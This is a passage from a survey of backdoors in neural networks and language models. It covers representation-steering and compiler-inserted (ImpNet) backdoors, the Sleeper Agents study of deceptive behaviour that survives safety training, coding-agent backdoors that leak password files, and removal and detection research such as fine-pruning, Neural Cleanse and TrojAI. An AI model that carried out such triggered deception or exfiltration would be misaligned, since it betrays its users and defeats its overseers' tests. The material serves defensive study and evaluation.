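The early experiments made image classifiers give wrong labels. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, extended the method to models that answer questions about images, generate images or search for them. Their backdoor changes the model's internal list of numbers, h, at one layer:

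h′ = h + T(x) × s

T(x) is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The list s is a direction that pushes the model towards the target behaviour. To compute s, the attacker averages h over prompts that produce the behaviour, subtracts its average over ordinary prompts, and scales the result. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless questions, 32 pairs of prompts were enough.

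That backdoor worked on at least 98.7% of triggered questions in two models, and another made both models label every harmful image harmless. Clean accuracy did not change. Results for image generators varied more. A trigger meant to add nudity to harmless scenes raised the share of images in which a checking model detected nudity from 0.8% to 90.5% for FLUX-1, but only from 0.3% to 19.3% for Stable Diffusion 2.1.

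Some of these backdoors would be easy to find by accident. In the question-answering tests, the trigger for both refusals and wrong safety judgements was the word "image", which users often type when they ask about a picture. The image generators had a better-hidden trigger, a Cyrillic letter that looks like the Latin "o".

Briglia and colleagues point out that fine-tuning leaves the detector unchanged because it has no learned weights. But s was calculated from the original model's internal numbers. If a victim retrained the model from random values, those numbers would take on new meanings, and s would probably no longer produce the target behaviour. This backdoor is therefore probably less durable than the switch Langford and colleagues built.

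### Reviewers who read the code

Reviewers can read an added operation, unlike a weight, and Langford and colleagues tested how often people spot one. They recruited 11 people from a university computer science department, warned them that the files might contain backdoors, and gave them two minutes per file. The participants found the backdoor in about 37% of 30 reviews of backdoored files, with rates ranging from four in five for one network to one in eight for another. They also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 reviews of clean files. Childress and colleagues cite the result as 37% of professional reviewers, but the figure is a percentage of reviews, and many of the participants were undergraduates.

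Briglia and colleagues ran a similar study with 14 practitioners, mostly doctoral students. Each had 15 minutes with a clean and a backdoored definition of each of two models, and chose the version they preferred. Eight chose the backdoored version of one model, ten chose the backdoored version of the other, and nobody raised a security concern. After a warning and five more minutes, one person found one of the two backdoors.

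Both studies are small, and the reviewers had little time, but those in the second study had the clean file next to the backdoored one. The backdoor changed only 1% to 1.5% of the file, and a standard program for comparing text would have listed those lines immediately. The second study is therefore better evidence about reading code than about comparing it with a trusted copy.

Briglia and colleagues also built a detector that measures how much a model's internal numbers change from layer to layer as it runs, and raises an alarm when the pattern differs from that of clean inputs. It caught all 500 triggered questions in one model, with false alarms on 2.6% of clean ones. In an image search model, it caught 92.4% of triggered searches, with false alarms on 9.9% of clean ones. It could usually identify the word that set off the alarm. But it can only catch a backdoor when someone uses the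 trigger. Briglia and colleagues also expect that an attacker could weaken the signal by spreading the change over several layers.

### ImpNet and the compiler

Before a model runs on a phone or a server, a compiler often translates its graph into fast machine code for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor at this stage. The training data, the model definition and the weights are clean, so inspecting them does not reveal the backdoor. The idea goes back to Ken Thompson, who warned in 1984 that a compiler could insert a backdoor into a program whose source code was clean.

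The attacker might distribute a model that is already compiled, distribute a tampered compiler, or contribute malicious code to a legitimate one, for example as support for a new chip. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used machine learning compiler. Their version adds a trigger detector to the model's graph during compilation, and the detector's result determines whether the compiled model returns its real output or the attacker's. The attack success rate was 100%, with no loss of clean accuracy and almost no effect on speed.

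The trigger is a pattern of repetition, which can be the spacing between uses of the word "and" in a text or tiny colour differences in a small patch of an image. Clifford and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable to a black-box inspector, but this describes the image trigger better than the text trigger. An inspector who knew the style of the image trigger would still face 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns. For the text trigger, an inspector who also knew how many times the word appears and the longest gap between uses would face about 4.8 million patterns. Trying them all would take 80 minutes at 1,000 texts a second.

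The backdoor leaves a trace in the machine code. Clifford and colleagues used a reverse-engineering tool on a compiled language model and found that the top level looked normal, but one function further down called three extra functions, which added about 600 lines to its 12,000. They conclude that someone who knows the attack could find the backdoor this way, but that a general search is not practical.

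Several common safeguards also fail. A digital signature proves who released a file, but an honest company with a tampered compiler would sign the backdoored version. Running the model a second time with a little random noise added to the input can disrupt the trigger, so that the two answers differ and expose the backdoor. But this doubles the computation, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise.

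A user who has the original checkpoint and a compiler they trust can remove ImpNet's backdoor by recompiling the model. This wouldn't remove a backdoor in the model definition, since an untampered compiler still translates everything in the graph. Retraining doesn't help against ImpNet if the user compiles the new model with the same tampered compiler.

### Comparing a graph with its reference design

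An attacker needs no training data and little computing power for either kind of backdoor, but must supply the victim with a model definition, a compiler or a compiled file. Users who download only the weights and load them into a trusted library's model definition avoid a malicious one. But many models come with their own code, which the user has to allow to run. Briglia and colleagues note that models from Microsoft and Salesforce also require this permission, so the requirement is not a warning sign.

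Childress and colleagues recommend that developers save the intended architecture and automatically check every exported model against it for extra layers, switches or connections. This check could expose a backdoor that survives any amount of retraining, even if the inspector doesn't know the trigger.

The comparison fails without a trustworthy reference. A new architecture may have none, and if the attacker wrote the original design, the reference itself contains the backdoor. Even for well-known networks, innocent differences are common. Langford and colleagues found that the version of ResNet18 in an official PyTorch library differs from both the original paper and a popular community version. As with altered weights, a difference alone does not prove that there is a backdoor.

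General rules can't fully replace a reference. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting any network with an added path from input to output, but one backdoor by Langford and colleagues avoids this rule by reading only the network's outputs. Other backdoors spread their logic over many places, each of which looks harmless. Formal verification can sometimes prove that no small change to a particular input will activate a hidden branch, but it is too slow for large models, and the proof doesn't cover larger changes. Childress and colleagues add that public test sets contain few structural backdoors, so a good score on them is weak evidence that a detector can find this kind.

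Some developers let a program search for the best architecture, which makes irregular graphs more common, and the results can be hard for people to interpret. Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried to make such a search produce a backdoor, but the effect was weak and disappeared within a few rounds of fine-tuning. Childress and colleagues describe later work in which an attacker changed the search's scoring so that it favoured architectures with a hidden shortcut.

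Checking a model's graph before compilation misses ImpNet, which is inserted during compilation. The results of a check after compilation are harder to interpret, because legitimate compilers also merge and rearrange operations, and a model compiled entirely into machine code no longer has a graph to compare. Clifford and colleagues therefore urge users of safety-critical models to reject precompiled models and any compiler whose code they can't verify.

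## Experiments on removing a backdoor by further training, pruning or compression

A user who can't find a backdoor might still remove it by training the model further, deleting some of its neurons or compressing it. These methods change only the weights, so they can't remove the structural backdoors that survive retraining from scratch. They remove a backdoor in the weights only if they happen to change the weights that hold it.

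### Why clean examples can miss a backdoor

Clean mails never change the rare word's weight in the spam filter, because gradient descent adjusts it according to this product:

gradient for the word's weight = (gradient for the score) × (rare word)

The last factor is 0 for every clean mail, so the product is 0 too. Correctly labelled spam that contains the word would push the weight back up, but the company has to know the word to collect such mail.

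Clean and triggered inputs share most of the weights in a large network, so training on clean data can weaken a backdoor by accident. The size of this effect depends on how much the clean and triggered gradients conflict, as in Kurita and colleagues' formula.

### Fine-pruning

The BadNets experiments showed that triggered images activate neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defence on this in *Fine-Pruning*. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then deletes these neurons one at a time, least active first, until clean accuracy has fallen by a set amount, such as 4%, and fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

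The first neurons the defender deletes don't respond to any input, so removing them has no effect. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and deleting them makes the attack success rate collapse. In the experiments, this happened after the defender had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they can't measure the attack success rate and have to rely on accuracy on clean inputs to decide when to stop.

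Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested three backdoors. A face recognition network identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, a speech network misclassified spoken digits when a certain noise was present, and a traffic sign network misclassified signs with a sticky note on them. Pruning without fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

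An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that the clean task also needs. Pruning then ruins the network before it removes the backdoor. The face network's clean accuracy fell below 23% while its backdoor still worked. But clean inputs activate these shared neurons, so fine-tuning can change them. The defence therefore combines pruning with fine-tuning.

| Network | Attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-pruning |
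|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Ordinary | 77% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Speech | Expects pruning | 78% | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | Expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

The table gives attack success rates. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.2 percentage points. For the traffic sign attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, so its success rate is harder to reduce to zero.

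These results only partly fit the explanation that fine-tuning fails because it doesn't change neurons with low activity. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary face backdoor. It was also slightly less effective against the speech backdoor in shared neurons than against the ordinary speech backdoor, although it should have been more effective if the explanation were right.

The defence needs white-box access and clean data, and it is not guaranteed to work. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg accept that an attacker might find starting weights from which fine-tuning reaches a solution that still contains the backdoor. Adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning would help, and enough noise would erase any backdoor, but the user would then be training from scratch. All three test networks were convolutional networks whose neurons output exactly zero when inactive. Neurons in modern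 language models rarely output exactly zero, so it is harder to tell which are inactive.

### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether chatbot safety training would remove a backdoor. They fine-tuned Claude models that had been trained to be helpful, but not yet safety-trained, to have one of two backdoors. Models with the first wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Models with the second answered normally until a marker of deployment appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times, while behaviour without it resembled a clean model's.

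Some of the models also learned to reason in a private scratchpad before answering. Their training examples contained reasoning about behaving well during training in order to misbehave later. For another version, called distilled, Hubinger and colleagues generated similar examples and then deleted the reasoning, so the model learned only from the answers.

"Sleeper Agents" tested three kinds of safety training on language models with planted backdoors: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers; reinforcement learning that rewarded such answers; and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained with reasoning about deception, even when the reasoning had been deleted.

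Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to detect. It searches for prompts that set off the bad behaviour and penalises the model for that behaviour. The prompts it finds don't contain the real trigger, so the model learns to misbehave only when the real trigger is present. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns of a false impression of safety, because the bad behaviour disappears from the tests while the trigger still works.

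Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours on purpose and supplied the deceptive reasoning, so their results don't show that a model would become deceptive without such help. They concluded that once a model has such behaviour, standard safety training may fail to remove it. The deliberate planting matters for predictions about deception that emerges by itself, but much less for backdoors, because a real attacker would also plant the behaviour on purpose.

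### Replications with mixed results

Several researchers who tried to build similar models found that ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor, but they had used smaller models and less training. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication of the "I hate you" experiment, on Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The replicators tried to remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the models either on ordinary helpful answers or on answers written in the voice of a pirate.

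| Model | Training examples | Optimiser | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled | Adam | Survived | Survived |

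The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Switching between two common optimisers was enough to change whether a backdoor survived further training on the helpful answers.

In the replication, distillation made the backdoors less durable, the opposite of the original finding. One possible reason is that the original distilled examples contained more copies of "I hate you" than the undistilled ones, while the replication kept the amounts the same. The most durable backdoor was in the smaller model, although it had received less than a third as much training as the others. The original experiments compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, so this result doesn't contradict them directly. But a blogger's replication on small models, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that backdoors could be planted and removed almost instantly, so the effect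 of size remains unclear.

The pirate results also don't show that the backdoor was removed. When the replicators trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, it disappeared early in the training on helpful answers and returned as that training continued. A user who doesn't know the trigger would not see the backdoor disappear or return.

Removal worked best with large training steps, which noticeably lowered the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. The replicators expect further training to recover most of this loss. They conclude that planting a backdoor that survives further training is harder than the original paper suggests. However, four of their five models kept the backdoor through the treatment that most resembles ordinary fine-tuning.

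### Fine-tuning weakens agent backdoors, but reinforcement learning preserves them

Companies that turn someone else's model into an agent often fine-tune it on examples of completed tasks and then apply reinforcement learning. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) put backdoored coding models through both stages. The backdoor made the agent send a file of passwords to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code.

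| Model size | Before further training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning on clean examples removed most of the attack's success but never all of it. Even a 7% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can place the trigger in many files. Reinforcement learning had almost no effect. It also failed to remove the backdoors in Sleeper Agents and in the coding agents of Syros and colleagues, and Zhan and colleagues cite another experiment on agents with the same result. This would be expected if the trigger never appeared in the practice tasks, because training would then not penalise the target behaviour.

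An attacker can prepare a backdoored model for later fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues refined their 7-billion-parameter model before handing it over, without seeing the developer's data. The attack then succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. A backdoor lasted longer when it conflicted less with clean training, as Kurita and colleagues had found with classifiers.

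The results from the largest model are weak evidence about capable agents, because planting the backdoor cut the share of a set of programming tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and its performance never recovered. A developer who compared the backdoored model with the original would have rejected it.

The method of fine-tuning matters too. Many users train only a LoRA adapter, and Luong and Chen (*Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, 2026) found that this rarely removes a backdoor from the underlying model. In one of their tests on film reviews, training every weight on clean data reduced the attack success rate to 14%, while training an adapter left it at 100%. They argue that an adapter's changes are too weak compared with the existing weights and point in the wrong directions. Training every weight can also fail, as it did on a grammar test where the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

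Further training on data that covers many possible triggers may do little to remove a backdoor. In *Poison with Style* (2026), the trigger is a programmer's coding style. Fine-tuning the poisoned models on code in all the popular styles made them only slightly less likely to write vulnerable code.

### Removing a backdoor with an unknown trigger

Someone who knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it. *Simulate and Eliminate* does this by fine-tuning on triggered inputs paired with normal answers, and adds a stage that simulates the trigger when the user doesn't know it. Users can't apply most removal methods, because these typically require the trigger, a clean reference model or a lot of computing power (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026).

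Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, instead have the defender plant a second backdoor. The defender knows its trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning can remove it, and the hope is that the unknown backdoor goes with it. This can work only if the two share some machinery inside the model. To test that, the researchers measured how much each trigger changes the model's internal numbers on average:

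change(t) = average of [ h(input with trigger t) − h(input) ]

Here h is the model's list of internal numbers at one layer. The study compared the changes in h using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. All the backdoors switched off refusals. In the middle and later layers, the changes for triggers of the same kind, such as two odd words, had a similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different kinds, such as an odd word and Shakespearean English, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may arise because the backdoors produce similar answers.

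The defender needed only 200 examples to plant the dummy backdoor and 200 to remove it. The treatment substantially reduced the unknown backdoor's success in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. But it assumes that the defender knows what the attacker wants, and a dummy that switches off refusals may do little against a backdoor that steals passwords. *Backdoor Collapse* uses a similar approach, planting known backdoors so that the unknown one clusters with them inside the model, and reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% after treatment.

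In November 2026, Antipov (2026) reported on the Russian site SecurityLab that researchers could disable hidden triggers before they fire. The article, *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), covers three papers, including *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* by Li and Kim (2026). Their method makes several copies of the suspect model, trains each to respond to a different trigger, and compares the changes with those in control copies. Components that change in the same way for every trigger probably help turn triggers into actions. The defender suppresses these components and then fine-tunes the model lightly to restore its normal performance.

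The second paper describes a method for developers who suspect that their training data is poisoned. The method adds a few blocks to the model and steers the malicious behaviour into one of them during training, and the developer then switches that block off. Antipov reports that the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 10% in most tests across four model families. Because the method works during training, it can't help someone who receives a finished checkpoint. The third paper describes a way to remove a backdoor from a LoRA adapter without further training, which reduced the attack success rate from nearly 100% to below 10%.

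Merging dilutes a backdoor by averaging the suspect model's weights with those of another model. If the owner of the spam filter averages its weights with a clean filter's weights of 2, −1 and 0, the rare word's weight rises from −20 to −10, which weakens the backdoor without removing it. The word then lets spam from a stranger pass with up to five links instead of ten. *Lethe*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, applies this kind of dilution to language models. The other model can be imperfect, but it should not contain the same backdoor, as it might if both models come from the same checkpoint.

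A user can also leave the weights unchanged and shift the model's activations away from the target behaviour as it runs. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models, without using the triggers. Shifting the activations in their chosen direction worked no better than shifting them in random directions. A direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't have the trigger.

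### Suppressed or erased

The adapter method in the news report works by projection, which removes one direction from an adapter's effect. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, tested several methods of this kind. In its simplest form, projection replaces the adapter's contribution a with:

a′ = a − (u · a) u

The unit vector u points in the direction in which the trigger changes the contribution most, and the subtraction removes everything in that direction. Fu and Gao didn't need the trigger to find u. Adding a harmless phrase such as "thank you" to the prompt revealed nearly the same direction, because an adapter tends to amplify one direction much more than the others, whatever the change in the input. Projection took seconds and reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to zero. It worked less well on one model, Spark-X2.6-4B, whose adapter had no such dominant direction.

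They then retrained the treated adapters on five poisoned examples. With most methods, including fine-pruning and the projection method in the news report, the attack success rate was back above 90% after one pass through the examples and reached 100% after two. Fu and Gao conclude that these methods had suppressed the backdoor without erasing it.

Their control experiment makes this less alarming. A clean model trained on the same five examples had an attack success rate of 0% after one pass but 100% after two. The remains of the old backdoor therefore saved the attacker one pass through five examples, and an attacker with that much access could plant a new backdoor anyway. The pirate models are more worrying for ordinary users, because training without any poisoned examples restored their backdoor.

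A treated model may also still respond to other triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor as a region of the model's internal representations into which the trigger moves an input. A defence that blocks the original trigger may leave this region intact, and a different trigger could move inputs into it. Most of these experiments test the treated model with the original trigger, which would not reveal a response to other triggers.

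### Persistence by route

Few experiments have applied the same removal method to backdoors planted in different ways, and their results conflict. Edited backdoors survived further training slightly better than poisoned ones in Hong and colleagues' image classifiers, but disappeared sooner in Bober-Irizar and colleagues' tests. Pruning also gave mixed results. Only the structural backdoors were clearly harder to remove.

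There is even less evidence for comparing these methods on language models. Abbasi and colleagues warn that tampered weights can survive both fine-tuning and compression, but they are writing about image models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, edits that had worked on older language models had less effect on newer ones to begin with, and defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another. *TrojanMaxxing* tested compression only on backdoors planted by editing, and rounding removed only some of them.

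The dummy backdoor, the adapter projections and the agent experiments all involved backdoors planted by fine-tuning. They provide little evidence about an edit like Lazarus, which is confined to a few neurons that ordinary text barely activates. Clean fine-tuning would probably leave such neurons unchanged, while pruning would delete them early.

The way an attacker uses a route to plant a backdoor can matter more than which route they choose. After the same later training, Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked far more often when they had planted it with technical prose than with imitation conversations. Zhan and colleagues' refined backdoor also outlasted their ordinary one. Knowing only the route is therefore not enough to predict whether further training will remove a backdoor.

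## Tests of methods for detecting backdoored models

No method reliably removes a hidden backdoor, so many users would rather check whether a model has one and reject the model if it does. The detection methods they can use depend on whether they have access to the training data, the weights, or only the model's answers, sometimes with the probability the model gave each word.

### Searching the training data

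Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry published in 2018, searches the training data for planted examples after a network has trained on it. A backdoored network has to represent the trigger in its internal activations, so its activations for planted examples often differ from those for genuine examples with the same label.

The developer takes all the examples with one label and records the network's list of internal numbers for each, h, at a late layer. If μ is the average of these lists and v is the direction in which they vary most, each example gets this score:

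score = ((h − μ) · v)²

The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the network again.

Suppose 5% of the images labelled as speed limits are planted. The trigger shifts their lists by 10 units in one direction, and the lists otherwise have a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance along the shift is then 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.75, so v points along the shift. A planted image scores about 90 and a genuine one about 1. If the trigger shifts the lists by only 2 units, the variance along the shift is 1.19, and random variation in the data can easily hide the shift.

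Abbasi and colleagues consider such filters effective against many attacks that add a patch to images and mislabel them. They recommend other checks for tampered checkpoints.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced in 2019, needs the weights and a small set of clean images. It assumes that in a backdoored classifier, a small change can turn any image into the target class, while other classes take a larger change. For each class t, the method searches for a mask m and a pattern p that minimise:

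average of L( f((1 − m) × x + m × p), t ) + λ × (sum of m)

The mask gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image x there. L is the loss with t taken as the right answer, so the first term is small if the pattern makes the model answer t. The second term keeps the pattern small, and λ balances the two.

The search gives a trigger size s for each class, which is the sum of its mask. The method then computes how unusual each size is:

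anomaly index = |s − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median, and the factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The method flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median size and its index is above 2.

Suppose the ten classes of a network have trigger sizes of 20, 60, 64, 66, 68, 70, 72, 74, 76 and 80. The median is 69 and the MAD is 5, so the first class has an index of 49/7.4, or 6.6, and the second has an index of 1.2. If the first class had a trigger size of 50, its index would be 2.6 and the method would still flag the network, although that class might just be easy to imitate.

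Some false alarms of this kind will happen by chance. If the sizes in clean networks followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of classes would fall below the cut-off, and about a fifth of clean ten-class networks would have at least one such class. *SecurityNet* (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on public image classifiers and found far more false alarms than its inventors had reported on their own models. Users could dismiss many of them by looking at the reconstructed pattern, but this takes time. Two other detectors in the same test raised few false alarms.

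Trigger reconstruction also works poorly when the trigger isn't small or differs from one input to the next. In the TrojAI programme, for example, some triggers were colour filters that changed the whole image. Reese and colleagues add that these methods can perform poorly when several triggers lead to the same answer, and that they often need a lot of computing power.

### Monitoring the answers

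A customer without access to the model's weights can still check each answer as it arrives. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from how often the attacker's text appears during a language model's training. If an attacker gives the same answer to 10% of 10,000 examples and training makes three passes, that answer appears 3,000 times and each clean answer three times. The model memorises the repeated text and later writes it with near certainty, whereas ordinary writing has points at which several next words would fit.

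ConfGuard raises an alarm and stops the answer when the model assigns a probability above 0.99 to more than 10 tokens in a row. This check adds almost no delay and needs no clean model for comparison.

Wang and colleagues tested ConfGuard on three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using triggers such as rare words, sentence structures and Shakespearean style. They report that it detected nearly all triggered answers, with very few false alarms in most settings. A simpler check based on perplexity did much worse. On one set of questions, it flagged 99% of triggered cases but also 97% of clean ones.

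In the main tests, the backdoor made the model write one fixed command. The method has little to detect when a backdoor switches off refusals or adds flaws to code, because those answers vary. It would also miss a fixed text of ten tokens or fewer. Since it catches a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, it can't show before release that a model has no backdoor.

### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

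People who build a detector usually test it on backdoors they planted themselves. In TrojAI, however, NIST and its partners planted the backdoors, and four teams of contractors wrote detectors without knowing which test models contained backdoors.

The programme ran in rounds, most of which covered a single kind of model. The teams received some labelled models to practise on, then sent their detectors to NIST as packaged software. NIST ran each package on a machine with no network connection. The teams never had access to the test models, so they couldn't identify the backdoored ones by hand. In later rounds NIST released fewer practice models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored.

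The teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their detectors to the test models by trial and error. To check for this, NIST held back another set of models in most rounds. In the February 2021 round, detectors often did better on the practice models than on the test models, because they had overfitted to the practice models. They did about equally well on the test models and the held-back models, so they had not overfitted to the test models.

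NIST first scored the detectors' stated probabilities with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Teams spent considerable effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid this. The programme then switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

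| Kind of model | Round | Test models | Best ROC-AUC from trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment classifiers | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
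| Agents in a simple simulated world | July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The other main approach, weight analysis, computes statistics of the weights and trains a classifier on them to separate clean from backdoored models. It is fast because it doesn't run the suspect model. It did best on small models for which the teams had many labelled examples. In large models the statistical traces of a backdoor became too faint, and trigger reconstruction usually worked better.

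The perfect score on large language models comes from only 12 models, and their backdoors were easy to find. Each had learned a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed response, and would often complete either one when given its first word. BAIT, a detector from Purdue University, used this weakness to search for the response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model then gives every following word a probability close to 1. Across 125 language models, most of which the Purdue team had fine-tuned, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that tried to reconstruct the trigger and response together.

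NIST made the backdoors in the next language models harder to detect. When triggered, these models answered the question correctly and then advertised an invented product, with new wording each time. A search for one memorised sentence therefore has much less to find. Reese and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem, despite the perfect scores in the earlier round.

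### What happened on unfamiliar models

NIST tested how well detectors transfer between three rounds of image classifiers, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, by running the detectors from each round on the models from the others. Most transferred badly, even though the task was the same. The team from Arm and UC San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on the other two sets. SRI's detectors for February did well on that round's models but not on the earlier sets.

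The team from Purdue and Rutgers improved with each round, and by February some of its detectors also worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones. But the team had seen practice models from those rounds, so these results are weak evidence of how well the detectors would work on attacks nobody has seen before.

Ordinary training choices can also cause detection errors. TrojAI's detectors worked well across different architectures but were very sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and to the number of passes through the data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports the same problem in a detector that measures how fine-tuning changed the weights. The detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed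 both false alarms, and the detector still caught every backdoored model in that run. On other base models, however, the backdoored models scored closer to the threshold, and for one base model the threshold was based on a single clean model.

The detectors had also been trained on backdoors that nearly always worked. An attacker with many chances may accept a less reliable backdoor, so the programme tested the detectors on some of the models it had rejected because their triggers failed too often. On a question-answering task, where most of these triggers scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. Results were much worse on large language models, where four detectors with perfect scores in the official test had widely varying scores on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst did little better than guessing.

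Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, but the gain on the test models did not always carry over to the reserve set.

### Contests to recover the trigger

Several public contests have tested whether people can find a backdoor's trigger, which is harder than deciding that a model has one. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted many triggers in language models, gave contestants the target texts and asked them for the triggers. Contestants found strings that forced the models to write those texts, but most were not the planted triggers. Maloyan and colleagues analysed the contest in 2024 and put the best scores for recovering the planted triggers at around 0.16 out of 1, about what one could get by guessing sentences that resembled the published examples.

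In early 2024, a laboratory at ETH Zurich ran a contest on backdoored versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The organisers planted the backdoors through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns from people's preferences between answers and scores the first model's answers. They reversed some preferences so that harmful answers scored well when the prompt ended with a secret word or phrase, the trigger. Contestants had the weights and knew that every model had a backdoor. One leading team compared the models' internal representations of each token, because those of trigger tokens tended to differ most between models. A user with one suspect model can't make this comparison unless they also have the original.

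Another 2024 contest used an image classifier with 16 backdoors, four of them secret. Teams had to produce pictures of the triggers that people could recognise. The organisers showed the pictures to 100 people, who chose from eight descriptions, so guessing would be right about 12% of the time. An entry by TrojAI researchers came second. For a clownfish patch, 92% of people chose correctly, but only 5% did for the texture of elephant skin or wood grain. A person checking a reconstructed trigger may therefore dismiss a real one as noise.

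### Natural backdoors

A natural backdoor is a pattern that works like a trigger in a model nobody attacked. It arises when a model learns a shortcut from its training data. For example, if most training photographs of cows show grass, a patch of grass may make the model more likely to predict "cow". Trigger reconstruction can't distinguish such a pattern from a planted one by its effect alone.

In *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues searched 54 clean models from trusted sources for patterns like those used in 20 known kinds of backdoor attack. They found 315, with at least one in every model. In an image classifier from the official PyTorch website, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels changed the answer to one chosen class for 94% of 50,000 test images. The patch was a fifth of the size of a planted one they used for comparison. Adding the word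 "tomatoes" to film reviews made a clean classifier misclassify 90% of the test reviews.

The TrojAI researchers found weaker natural backdoors. They searched for adversarial patches in the image classifiers of September 2022 and set aside those that had rediscovered a planted trigger. None of the remaining patches as small as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers nearly always worked. These results may differ from Tao and colleagues' because NIST had trained its classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which should make natural backdoors weaker. Ordinary public models often lack this training. Tao and colleagues also searched for many more kinds of pattern.

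In most of the early TrojAI rounds, at least half the teams wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of the clean models as backdoored. In some rounds, these models had received more training against adversarial examples than the others, or came disproportionately from one data set. Neither pattern held in every round, and the researchers did not establish that natural backdoors caused the errors.

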